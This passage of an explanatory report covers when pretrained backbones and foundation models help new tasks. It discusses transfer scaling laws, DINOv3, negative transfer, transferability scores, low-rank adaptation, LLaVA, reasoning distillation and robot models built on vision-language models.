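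Fine-tuning also needed less computing than training from scratch to reach the same error, not counting the computing used for pretraining. With 300 million characters of Python, the difference was large and grew with model size. With about 30 times as much Python, the best results for a given amount of computing were similar for both methods.

### Tests in other fields

Hernandez and colleagues studied one source-target pair and said that other pairs might not follow the same rule. Researchers have since tested several others.

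Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, used 774 training runs to extend the idea of effective data to models that learn many languages. In their formula, text in another language counts towards the target language at an exchange rate:

effective data = target text + τ₁ × text in language 1 + τ₂ × text in language 2 + …

If the rate from English to Swahili were 0.1, for example, 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English would count as 5 billion of Swahili. Repeated passes through the same text count for less each time. On mixtures of languages that Longpre and colleagues had not used to fit the formula, it explained 82% of the variation in error, compared with 61% for a standard scaling law that ignores transfer. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the same kind of exchange rate between types of scan.

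Longpre and colleagues also estimated that developers who want a model for one language do better to fine-tune a multilingual model if they plan to train on fewer than about 144 billion tokens, and to start from scratch if they plan to train on more than about 283 billion. The error bound that Tripuraneni and colleagues derived for frozen backbones also has a point beyond which starting from scratch is better. In both cases, reaching that point takes far more data than most single applications have.

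The effect of model size varies between fields. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, pretrained over 120 networks on 2.3 million recordings of the heart's electrical activity and fitted Hernandez and colleagues' formula to six new tasks. Fine-tuning saved data on all six, but larger networks gained less transferred data than smaller ones (the exponent for model size was negative). *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports the opposite for particle physics. In 300 fine-tuning runs with twelve model sizes, suitable pretraining reduced the error at every size, and larger models benefited more.

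Hernandez and colleagues had guessed that this exponent depends on the network's design and the target data, so some variation is unsurprising. A change of sign is more serious for anyone using the formula to plan. Pretraining has saved data in all these fields when data are scarce, but the constants for text and Python cannot predict how much it saves elsewhere.

*Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) shows that a source model can be trained without knowing its later uses in ridge regression, a simple method that fits a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights. The best penalty for training the source model depends only on the source data, so one source model can be the best starting point for many different targets. The proof covers only ridge regression, but the paper also reports language-model experiments that suggest similar behaviour.

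Fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset can be quick. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), a medium-sized model reached its lowest error on 3 million tokens in under 30 minutes on four graphics processors. The largest model took up to 7 hours on eight.

### DINOv3, a backbone for frozen use

Razavian and colleagues' frozen features usually performed worse than networks adapted to the task. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) tried to build a backbone good enough to use without adaptation. Meta's model has 6.7 billion weights, about 260 times as many as ResNet-50. The researchers selected its main training collection of 1.7 billion images from about 17 billion public Instagram images.

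A program cuts several pieces of different sizes out of each of these pictures and adjusts the network so that its output for one piece matches the output of a slowly changing copy of the network for another piece. To do this well, the network has to compute features that stay the same across different views of the same scene. Training that takes its targets from the data instead of from human labels is called self-supervised learning.

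During long training, the features for the whole picture kept improving, but after about 200,000 steps the features for small patches got worse, and tasks such as outlining objects depend on those. Siméoni and colleagues solved this with a method they call Gram anchoring. It measures how similar each patch in a picture is to every other patch, and trains the network to keep these similarities close to those in an earlier version of itself. The features themselves can still change. In one test, this raised the score for labelling every pixel of a scene from 50.3 to 55.7, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

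With its backbone frozen, DINOv3 scored 66.1 on COCO object detection. Siméoni and colleagues trained only 100 million weights to reach that score, while the best earlier system scored 66.0 after its makers fine-tuned about 2 billion. On ADE20k, a standard test of labelling every pixel, DINOv3 scored 63.0 and tied with the best fine-tuned system. It also set records for estimating distances from a single photograph on nearly every measure the team used.

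The heads in these systems are much larger than the reserve's. The one for ADE20k has 927 million weights, about 36 times as many as all of ResNet-50. With a simple linear head, the score was 55.9 instead of 63.0. The heads were also pretrained. The detection head, for instance, trained on another large collection of labelled pictures before it trained on COCO. DINOv3 therefore shows that developers can match the best systems without changing the backbone, but for the hardest tasks this takes a lot of additional training.

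Simple classification needs far less. With linear heads, DINOv3 reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly behind the 89.3% of the best rival, which had learned from captioned pictures. It also trailed on the average of twelve smaller collections, 93.0% to 94.5%. It led 89.8% to 87.0% on iNaturalist 2021, a large collection of pictures of plant and animal species and the test closest to the reserve's task.

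Siméoni and colleagues also tested the backbone on satellite images, which look quite different from photographs on Instagram. With frozen weights and ordinary colour images, it averaged 81.6% on six classification tasks. The best specialised model averaged 79.9%, even though it was fine-tuned and could also use infrared and other bands. In estimating tree height, the general backbone reduced the average error from the previous best of 2.42 metres to 2.17, and a second version of DINOv3, pretrained on 493 million satellite images, reduced it to 2.02. Other researchers continue to use DINOv3 frozen. *GramLoop* (2026) improves its patch features without further training, and *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reviews medical work that uses the frozen model.

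DINOv3's main pretraining run took 61,440 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about ten days on the 256 chips that Siméoni and colleagues used. It consumed 47 megawatt-hours of electricity, which they compare to driving an electric car 240,000 kilometres. They estimate that the whole project used roughly 9 million hours of processor time, nearly 150 times as much as the main run. Someone who downloads DINOv3 does not have to repeat any of this work, including the experiments that failed. These figures do not measure the total savings across many applications.

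A large backbone takes a lot of computing to run, and every user has to run it on every image. The full DINOv3 needs about 3,550 billion arithmetic operations to process an image of 256 by 256 pixels. To reduce this, Siméoni and colleagues used distillation to train a family of smaller backbones on its outputs. The largest of these has 840 million weights and performs about as well as the original. The smallest has 21 million, fewer than ResNet-50, and needs only 12 billion operations per image. It is less accurate, scoring 47.0 on ADE20k with a linear head, against 55.9 for the full model.

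## When does a pretrained backbone help little or not at all?

He, Girshick and Dollár found that object detectors trained without ImageNet pretraining could eventually catch up with pretrained ones. Soon afterwards, other researchers reported tasks on which a pretrained backbone barely improved accuracy, including some where developers routinely used one.

### Cars and aircraft

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019), Kornblith, Shlens and Le tested 16 image networks on 12 photo datasets, each with 2,040 to 75,750 training images. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier on frozen features, fine-tuned the whole network, and trained the same architecture from scratch.

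Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on the other collections. The correlation was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 with fine-tuning, where 1 is a perfect match. Kornblith and colleagues had retrained all these networks with the same settings. When they used the weights that developers had released publicly, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. The cause was a few training settings, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network memorises less. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but damaged the frozen features about as much as replacing the best network with the worst. Fine-tuning removed most of the damage. A developer who downloads the network with the highest ImageNet score and freezes it may therefore get poor features.

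Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset, but on two datasets the gain was tiny. The best network labelled 93.3% of images correctly on Stanford Cars with pretraining and 92.7% without it. On FGVC Aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. Both datasets are small, with 8,144 and 6,667 training images, so pretraining should have helped more.

The likely reason is that ImageNet's labels do not require the distinctions these tasks depend on. ImageNet has more pictures of cars (12,455) than Stanford Cars, but sorts them into only 10 broad types, while Stanford Cars has 196 categories by make, model and year. The nature reserve's task is a better match, since 59 of ImageNet's categories are birds.

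Pretraining still saved time on cars and aircraft. Across all 12 collections, fine-tuning took an average of 1,151 steps to come close to its best result, and training from scratch took 19,531, or 17 times as many. With very few pictures, pretraining also improved accuracy on every collection, but on aircraft the advantage disappeared by 1,600 pictures, or 16 per category.

### Medical images

By 2019, most developers of medical image classifiers started from ImageNet weights. In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether this helped. Their main task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in about 250,000 photographs of the retina. They measured the chance that a network scores a random diseased eye higher than a random healthy one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

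Trained on all the photographs, ResNet-50 reached 96.7% with pretraining and 96.4% without it. A network with about a twentieth as many weights reached 95.8% either way. On 223,000 chest X-rays, pretraining made ResNet-50 slightly worse at detecting some conditions and slightly better at others.

Raghu and colleagues then investigated what the pretrained weights contributed. In one experiment, they drew new random weights for each layer with the same average and spread as the pretrained ones. This destroys every feature but keeps the scale of the weights, which affects how fast a network can learn. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on retina photographs, in per cent.

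| Training pictures | Random weights | Random weights at the pretrained scale | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2 | – | 94.6 |
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 images, setting the initial weights to the right scale was enough to gain 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added, and it also sped up training. Useful features seemed to come only from the lowest layers, and in the first layer, edge detectors generated from a formula worked as well as learned ones.

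Part of the gain from pretraining with scarce data also came from using an oversized network. With 5,000 pictures, a network about a third the size of ResNet-50 reached 93.6% from scratch, compared with 92.2% for ResNet-50, and pretraining raised the smaller network's score only to 93.9%. But the pretrained ResNet-50 still scored highest, at 94.6%, so a developer with few pictures would have got a worse result without pretraining.

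*Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) gives a more extreme example of a speed gain without useful features. Its target task was to memorise random labels for images. Over a certain range, a round of pretraining on images made of random pixels saved more than one round of training on the target task, even though random pixels contain nothing to learn. Faster training is therefore weak evidence that a backbone's features suit a new task.

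### Newer backbones on practical tasks

Even where pretraining helps, a better backbone may not help more. All 12 datasets that Kornblith and colleagues used came from the web, as ImageNet did. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) repeated the comparison in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* with six datasets assembled for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 pretrained networks, whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%, and tuned the training settings for each.

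Overall, target scores tended to rise with ImageNet scores, but much of that trend came from the weakest networks. The table covers only networks above 70% on ImageNet and shows how many points the target score (0 to 100) rose for each additional percentage point on ImageNet.

| Target task | Training pictures | Rise per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images of cells | 22,582 | 0.29 |
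| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 14,071 | 0.11 |
| Melanoma | 46,372 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 17,118 | 0.02 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 2,930 | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite images | 21,600 | 0.00 |

On four of the six tasks, years of progress on ImageNet made almost no difference. Most networks exceeded 99% on the satellite task, but the others had room for improvement. For retinopathy, training on more heavily distorted and recoloured images added about 3 points, while the larger ResNet-152 did slightly worse than ResNet-50.

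The camera traps are an exception that matters to the reserve. These automatic cameras photograph passing animals, often at odd angles or half out of view. Networks that did better on ImageNet also identified the animals better, and a large network pretrained on captioned web pictures did better still, with 83.4% accuracy. ImageNet's many animal categories may explain this. But similarity to ImageNet cannot fully explain the results across datasets, because protein images benefited most despite looking nothing like ImageNet, and cassava leaves hardly benefited even though they appear in ordinary photographs. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of categories, the amount of training data and the size of the networks as explanations. They suspect that pretraining on ever more web pictures mainly helps with other web pictures.

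The results of this study show that replacing an adequate backbone with a newer one often gains little. Every network in the study was pretrained, so the results are not evidence that the developers could have done without a pretrained backbone.

Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, had already found a similar levelling-off on a much larger scale. They collected more than 4,800 results from networks with 10 million to 10 billion weights, pretrained on either 14 million or 303 million pictures. Most of the tests used frozen features and at most 25 examples per category. For each target task, they fitted a curve through the best results:

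target error = *k* × (source error)^α + *e*

Here *k* and α are constants that depend on the pair of tasks, and *e* is the target error that would remain if the network made no mistakes on the source task. If *k* is 0.5, α is 1 and *e* is 0.1, halving the source error from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces the target error from 0.3 to 0.2, but even perfect performance on the source task leaves a target error of 0.1.

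For many tasks, *e* was well above zero. It changed with the source collection and fell when there were more target examples, so ambiguous pictures and wrong labels could not fully explain it. On the tasks that levelled off earliest, such as recognising types of tissue in bowel samples, features from a middle layer worked at least as well as those from the top layer. The upper layers had kept improving on the source task without learning the details that these target tasks needed.

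Abnar and colleagues improved some target results by penalising large weights in the head during pretraining, even though this made the network worse at its source task. The penalty seems to push useful information into the backbone. The best penalty differed between targets, so no single set of pretrained weights was best for all of them.

### Medical scans and electron microscopy in 2026

By 2026, developers of medical software could choose backbones pretrained on medical scans, which removes the most obvious mismatch with ImageNet. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 pretrained networks and two trained from scratch on the same 14 tasks. Most of the pretrained networks had trained on a collection of about 114,000 three-dimensional scans of the head and neck. Nine tasks involved outlining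 something, such as a tumour or an artery, and the other five involved predicting a single fact about the patient.

None of the 23 candidates ranked in the top three on every task. Seven different networks ranked first on at least one of the nine outlining tasks, and the best one at outlining multiple sclerosis lesions ranked 21st at outlining arteries in the brain. Narrowing the pretraining data to the type of scan used in the brain-age task made the network worse at estimating brain age, so choosing a backbone because its pretraining data seems similar to the task's data is also unreliable.

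The two networks trained from scratch did surprisingly well on some tasks. One came second at estimating brain age, ahead of all seven networks of the same design that had trained on the full collection of scans. The other came second at predicting survival. But the first ranked near the bottom at outlining kidneys and brain arteries. A pretrained network came first on each of the 14 tasks, though a poorly chosen one often did not beat training from scratch. Tang and colleagues did not measure how much the results vary when the same training is repeated, so small differences in rank are uncertain.

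*Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason why the best backbone changes with the task. The team, at University College London, compared two networks pretrained on prostate scans. ProFound learned by filling in hidden parts of a scan. ProViCNet learned to tell patches of tissue apart, with help from lesions doctors had marked. The team adapted both networks to five tasks and measured how far each network's features shifted during fine-tuning. A small shift suggests that the pretraining already suited the task.

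For both networks, gains over a specialised model were larger on tasks with smaller shifts, with correlations stronger than −0.8. ProFound gained most on image restoration tasks, such as correcting distortions (21%) and sharpening (16%). ProViCNet was best suited to outlining lesions and grading how suspicious a scan looks. On the grading task, ProFound scored 0.634 after pretraining and 0.620 from scratch, but the test set had only 148 patients, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Fine-tuning still took 28% to 69% less computing time than training from scratch on every task.

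This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each correlation is based on five tasks, and the two networks differ in design and data as well as training method. Huang and colleagues also describe ProFound's backbone as frozen while the new parts trained, which is hard to reconcile with a shift in its features. The shift can be measured only after fine-tuning, so it can't help anyone choose a backbone beforehand.

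Electron microscopy is a harder test for general-purpose backbones because its grey, grainy images look nothing like web photographs. In *Are Vision Foundation Models Foundational for Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation?*, Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann (2026) used three of these backbones to outline mitochondria, small structures inside cells. One was a smaller version of DINOv3 than the record-setting model. The score below is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area that either one covers, so 1 is perfect. The adapted version keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, a method known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

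| Backbone | Mouse brain, frozen | Mouse brain, adapted | Fruit fly, frozen | Fruit fly, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.723 | 0.818 |
| DINOv3 | 0.717 | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.568 | 0.624 | 0.573 | 0.679 |

The frozen features were useful, but every backbone improved with adaptation. On the mouse images, the best networks that other researchers had trained specifically for mitochondria still did better. Those networks had only 165 training images, though each image contains many labelled pixels. The general backbones were at some disadvantage in this comparison, because Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann trained them without distorted copies of the images. Their fruit fly results come from three test images.

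One result does favour general backbones. A single system trained on both collections did about as well as separate ones, even though a simple classifier could identify each image's collection from its features. A laboratory with several kinds of microscope image might accept a slightly lower score to have only one system to maintain.

### Negative transfer

In most of these cases, the worst outcome was that pretraining made no difference. When it makes the result worse, researchers call this negative transfer. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) gives a formal definition, and *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) uses it to measure the size of the harm:

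negative transfer gap = error with the source data − error of the same method without the source data

Transfer is negative if a method has higher error on the target task with the source data than without it. The definition uses the same method in both cases because otherwise a bad training procedure could look like a bad source task. Whether transfer is negative therefore depends on the method and the amount of target data, as well as on the two tasks.

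*When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026) reports a clear case in which pretraining on related equations made a network less accurate. The networks in this study predict how a physical system changes over time, and the target was Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. With 16 simulated examples of the target, the pretrained network had an error of 0.186, compared with 0.094 for the one trained from scratch. Pretraining did harm with as few as two examples. The study attributes the harm mainly to the pretrained weights, from which fine-tuning could not easily reach a good solution. This resembles the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues found in small language models.

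Pretraining on one task can improve performance on some new tasks but reduce it on others. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026), networks learned old video games by trial and error. Earlier training on Space Invaders raised the average score of one standard method on Breakout from 4.15 to 5.45, but halved its score on Pong, from 11.78 to 5.89. When the networks trained on the first game for 200 million steps instead of 10 million before switching, the earlier training either made no difference or hurt performance. The study suggests that long training had made the networks less able to learn anything new.

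How often a pretrained backbone fails to help depends on the field. For ordinary photographs it seems rare, since Kornblith and colleagues' pretrained networks failed to beat training from scratch in only 3 of 192 combinations of network and dataset. For physical simulations, games and some medical predictions, a developer has more reason to train a network from scratch as a check.

### Can developers pick the best backbone in advance?

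The surest way to choose a backbone is to fine-tune every candidate on the target task, but that can cost more than the project is worth. Researchers have therefore designed transferability scores, which estimate how well each candidate would do after fine-tuning. Computing one usually takes a single pass of the labelled target pictures through each frozen backbone. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, describe several:

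- LEEP uses the backbone's original head. If that head puts most of the reserve's chaffinches into one ImageNet category and few other birds, its answers are a good guide to the new labels, and the score is high.
- LogME measures how well a weighted sum of the features can explain the new labels. It averages over many possible weights instead of taking the best ones, so a lucky fit counts for less.
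- H-score is high when the features differ a lot between categories and do not duplicate each other.
- GBC treats each category as a cloud of points and measures how much the clouds overlap.
- PARC checks whether pictures with different labels also have different features, over all pairs of pictures.

All of these describe the features as they are before fine-tuning, although some, including LogME, aim to capture how they might adapt.

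To test a score, researchers compare its ranking of the candidates with their ranking after fine-tuning. A common measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives about 0. A weighted version counts the top of the list more heavily.

In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025), Singh, Hess and Vanschoren show that the usual test makes these scores look better than they are. The scores are used to rank 11 networks, many of which are larger and smaller versions of the same design, and the large ones nearly always perform best. The best score, LogME, had an average weighted tau of 0.57, while a fixed list, ordered roughly from the largest network to the smallest, reached 0.91 without using the target data. The researchers knew which networks tended to perform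 best when they wrote that list, so the comparison is not fair, but it shows that the test requires hardly any knowledge of the target task. When they kept only one network from each family, no score was reliable across the collections. The difference between two scores also did not show how much accuracy would differ. On photographs of pets, the same difference in LogME could correspond to an accuracy gap of 0.5 or 2.5 percentage points.

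There is also no single best transferability score to recommend. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022) found that GBC consistently beat H-score when the target was a dataset of street scenes, but consistently lost to it on ADE20k. Claßen and colleagues tested seven scores on eight medical datasets. They gave every candidate the same design, ResNet-18, so that only the pretraining data differed and a score could not do well by favouring large networks. The rankings changed when a different sample of the same target data was drawn, and they agreed poorly with the results of actual fine-tuning.

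Tang and colleagues got equally weak results from the established scores. On their five tasks with one prediction per patient, LogME's average tau was between 0.05 and 0.11, depending on the layers it used, and GBC's was −0.19. Their new method, InsightRank, uses different feature properties for different tasks and pairs of designs. It reached 0.35 on these tasks and 0.43 on the outlining tasks.

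For a developer, getting a good network onto the shortlist matters more than ranking every network correctly. When InsightRank picks three of the 23 networks, its shortlist includes the best one on four of the nine outlining tasks, compared with about one for random picks. On average, the best shortlisted network scored only 0.24 points out of 100 below the best of all 23. On seven of these tasks, fine-tuning three networks instead of 23 cut the recorded computing time from 1,820 hours to 258. But on the five patient-level tasks, the shortlist never included the best network, even though Tang and colleagues had used those tasks to develop the method.

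For a small project, direct comparison may be simpler than any of these scores. The reserve's staff can run their 1,000 photographs through several backbones, train a head on each set of frozen features, and test each head on 200 held-out photographs. At around 90% accuracy, chance shifts a result on 200 photographs by about 2 percentage points, so the comparison would identify a bad backbone but could not reliably tell which of two good ones is better.

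## How are language, robot and biology systems built on existing models?

An image classifier like the nature reserve's combines a pretrained backbone with a new head, and for a few years developers built language software in much the same way. In 2018, Howard and Ruder trained a network called ULMFiT to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned it to sort texts, for example film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. With 100 labelled examples, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on at least ten times as many. Later that year, Google's BERT set records on eleven language tasks. For each task, its developers added one output layer and fine-tuned the whole network, which took an hour or less on Google's specialised chips. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020 with 175 billion weights, often made fine-tuning unnecessary. Users wrote an instruction in plain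 words, sometimes with a few worked examples, without changing the weights. Researchers call a model like this, pretrained on broad data and meant for many uses, a foundation model.

Instructions alone cannot adapt a model to every task. A model that accepts only text cannot answer a question about a photograph, however the user words it, and some skills are hard to convey in a prompt. In these cases developers adjust the model's weights with little computation, connect it to another model, or train it on another model's outputs.

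### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the usual training program stores several other numbers for each weight, including running averages of its past adjustments. It also produces a complete new copy of the model for each application. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which reduces both the memory and the storage needed. Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann used this method on their microscope images.

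Suppose that one layer of a language model multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Low-rank adaptation leaves *W* frozen and adds a trainable correction made from two thin matrices:

output = *W* × input + *B* × (*A* × input)

Matrix *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so it reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 8. Matrix *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, so it expands those 8 numbers back to 4,096. The number 8 is the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) calculates the number of new weights as the rank times the sum of the input and output widths, which here is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. *W* has 16.8 million weights, so the developer trains 0.4% as many.

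All entries of *B* start at zero, so before training the model behaves exactly as the original does. After training, the developer can multiply *B* by *A* and add the result to *W*, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Alternatively, a company can keep one copy of the large model and store a small pair of matrices for each customer.

For GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 but cut training memory by only a factor of 3, because the frozen weights still have to be in memory. It matched or exceeded the accuracy of full fine-tuning on the four language models in the paper. But each correction can depend on only a few combinations of its inputs. This is enough when the new task needs a modest adjustment, as when a text model learns another text task.

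### Connecting an image backbone to a language model

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes LLaVA, which combined two existing models so that a language model could take images as input. LLaVA processed images with CLIP, a network OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions, and generated text with Vicuna, a chatbot academic researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and its layers process only these lists. A connecting layer converts image features into lists of the same length. In LLaVA-1.5, an improved version from later in 2023, CLIP divides a picture into 576 patches and computes 1,024 features for each. *X-LLaVA* (2024) explains that the connecting layer turns these into 5,120 numbers per patch. The larger of two Vicuna models uses the same number for each token. Vicuna then processes the 576 converted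 patches with the user's question and produces a text answer.

The original LLaVA used a single matrix for this conversion. LLaVA-1.5 used two layers, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024). At the sizes above, the two layers have about 31 million weights, compared with 13 billion in the language model.

*Large Multimodal Models* (2023) describes two stages of training. The LLaVA team first froze CLIP and Vicuna and trained only the connection between them, so that Vicuna could reproduce picture captions. They then trained the connection and Vicuna together on about 150,000 instructions and answers about pictures. GPT-4 had written these from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the pictures. LLaVA therefore reused GPT-4's outputs as well as the weights of CLIP and Vicuna. For LLaVA-1.5, the second stage used 665,000 examples, and both stages together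 took about a day on eight graphics processors.

On 90 test questions, LLaVA scored 85.1% as high as GPT-4. This figure is hard to interpret, because GPT-4 graded the answers, had written the training examples, and worked from written descriptions of the test pictures. A more informative result is that training only the connecting matrix in the second stage was enough for conversations about pictures, although it took longer. The two models therefore needed little more than a simple conversion to work together. Because CLIP had learned from captions, its features were already organised partly by language, so this result gives only weak support to Huh and colleagues' claim that image and language networks converge.

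Developers still use this design. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of models that combine images and text, treats LLaVA as the minimal template: a frozen image backbone, a small connection and a language model. Newer work often changes the connection. LLaVA takes its image features from one layer near the top of CLIP, which may leave out details that lower layers compute. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) takes features from every fourth layer of CLIP's 24 and feeds them into every fourth layer of a 32-layer Vicuna. Azizpour and colleagues found that the best layer depends on the task, which is a reason to expect this to help. Training skipped the first stage because it started from LLaVA-1.5's published weights, which only needed fine-tuning on 1.4 million examples.

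### Distillation and merged backbones

Distillation can teach a small model (the student) more than the right answers. For a photograph of a brambling, a larger model (the teacher) might give 70% to brambling, 28% to chaffinch and almost nothing to the other eight species. A student trained to reproduce these percentages also learns that the two finches look alike, which the label "brambling" alone would not convey. With language models, the teacher usually writes texts and the student trains to predict them token by token. With backbones, the student can learn to reproduce the teacher's features.

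A student can also learn from several teachers. This is useful because specialised backbones are good at different things, and running all of them on every picture takes a lot of computation. Averaging the models' weights takes less, but works only for closely related models. Earlier methods trained the student on all the teachers at once, so adding a teacher later meant repeating all the training.

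Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, add one teacher at a time. Before each addition, they freeze a copy of the current student. They then train the student to reduce two kinds of error together:

total error = mismatch with the new teacher + λ × mismatch with the frozen copy

The second term covers every skill the student already has, and λ sets how strongly training protects each one. The frozen copy replaces all the earlier teachers, so nobody has to run them again.

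The team started with a student of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, then added a model for human body poses, one for three-dimensional geometry, and finally SigLIP2, which matches pictures with text. The table shows the results of adding SigLIP2 directly to the DINOv2 student, which had scored 45.5 at labelling every pixel of a scene.

| Training method | ImageNet accuracy (new skill) | Labelling every pixel (old skill) |
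|---|---|---|
| Distillation from SigLIP2 alone | 82.6 | 35.4 |
| Low-rank adaptation | 76.2 | 45.7 |
| GRAFT | 81.2 | 46.0 |

Plain distillation taught the new skill best but damaged the old one. Low-rank adaptation protected the old skill, mainly because Zhao and colleagues removed the correction before testing that skill. But the student learned less of the new skill, apparently because the change it needed was too large for a low-rank correction. GRAFT lost little performance on either task.

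The student retained other skills less well. Its score for three-dimensional geometry fell from 84.2 to 81.8 when SigLIP2 was added, while the original geometry model scores 91.2. Its error in reconstructing the body's surface rose from 70.8 to 78.1 over the last two additions, about twice the original pose model's 36.9. Part of this gap arises because the student is a smaller network than any of its teachers. Other merged backbones beat GRAFT at poses and at matching pictures with captions, but they learned from different teachers and data, so the scores are not a fair comparison of the methods.

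### Reasoning from a thousand examples

Distillation has also given smaller models the ability to reason at length. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its model DeepSeek-R1 largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems many times, and training made it more likely to produce the kinds of working that led to correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a method for smaller models that takes less computation. The company fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained R1's written working.

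In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used far fewer examples. They started from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that could already follow instructions. From a pool of 59,000 problems, they selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Fine-tuning on these problems, with step-by-step working generated by one of Google's Gemini models, took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors.

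Both teams tested their models on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics contest for American school students. All the models in the table have 32 billion weights.

| Model | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning examples | 26.7 |
| Qwen with 1,000 random examples from the s1 pool | 36.7 |
| Qwen with the 1,000 selected examples | 50.0 |
| Qwen with all 59,000 examples | 53.3 |
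| DeepSeek's version, trained by reinforcement learning | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek's version, trained on 800,000 examples | 72.6 |

Training on the full pool raised the s1 result by one problem and took 394 hours of processor time instead of 7. Muennighoff and colleagues got a larger gain, to 56.7%, without further training. When the model was about to stop, their program sometimes added "Wait" to its working, which made it continue and often correct a mistake.

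Their explanation is that Qwen had already learned much of its reasoning ability in pretraining, and that the examples mostly taught it to use that ability. The large improvement from only 1,000 examples supports this. But DeepSeek's version scored much higher, which suggests that the number and source of the examples still matter, although the two teams started from slightly different Qwen models.

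DeepSeek's own comparison is a cleaner test of distillation. Training the 32-billion-weight model on R1's reasoning improved it far more than reinforcement learning did, and brought it close to the 79.8% scored by R1, which has 671 billion weights. Both projects depended on a teacher model that could already solve such problems, so their low costs leave out what DeepSeek and Google spent on developing the teachers.

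### Robots that start from vision-language models

Robot developers have much less data than language model developers, because people usually record demonstrations by steering a robot through each task. Robot developers therefore often start with a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text, and train it to produce movements. The result is called a vision-language-action model.

Google's RT-2 (2023) represented robot movements as text. It divided the range of each movement, such as how far the gripper should move left or right, into 256 steps and used a token for each step, so the language model could control a robot arm with the same output layer it used for words. In situations the robot data did not cover, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for Google's previous robot model. Pretraining on web pictures and text seems to explain much of the difference, since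 both models learned from similar robot demonstrations.

Later models used smaller backbones, partly because a robot may have to run the model on its own hardware. The table uses figures from *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) and, for π0.7, from The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

| Model | Pretrained parts | Total weights |
|---|---|---|
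| RT-2-X (a larger-scale successor to RT-2) | A vision-language model from Google's PaLI family | 55 billion |
| OpenVLA | DINOv2, SigLIP and Llama 2 | 7 billion |
| π0 | PaliGemma | 3.3 billion |
| π0.7 | Gemma 3 | 4.9 billion |

OpenVLA (2024), an open-weight model, joined two image backbones to a language model. Training it on 970,000 robot demonstrations took about two weeks on 64 graphics processors. In its developers' tests, it succeeded more often than RT-2-X, which is eight times as large. They could also adapt it to a new task in 10 to 15 hours on one graphics processor, using low-rank adaptation. *LLaRA* (2024) took fewer steps, fine-tuning a finished LLaVA model into a robot controller. That model already included Llama, Vicuna's chatbot training, CLIP, and the connection the LLaVA team had trained between CLIP and the language model.

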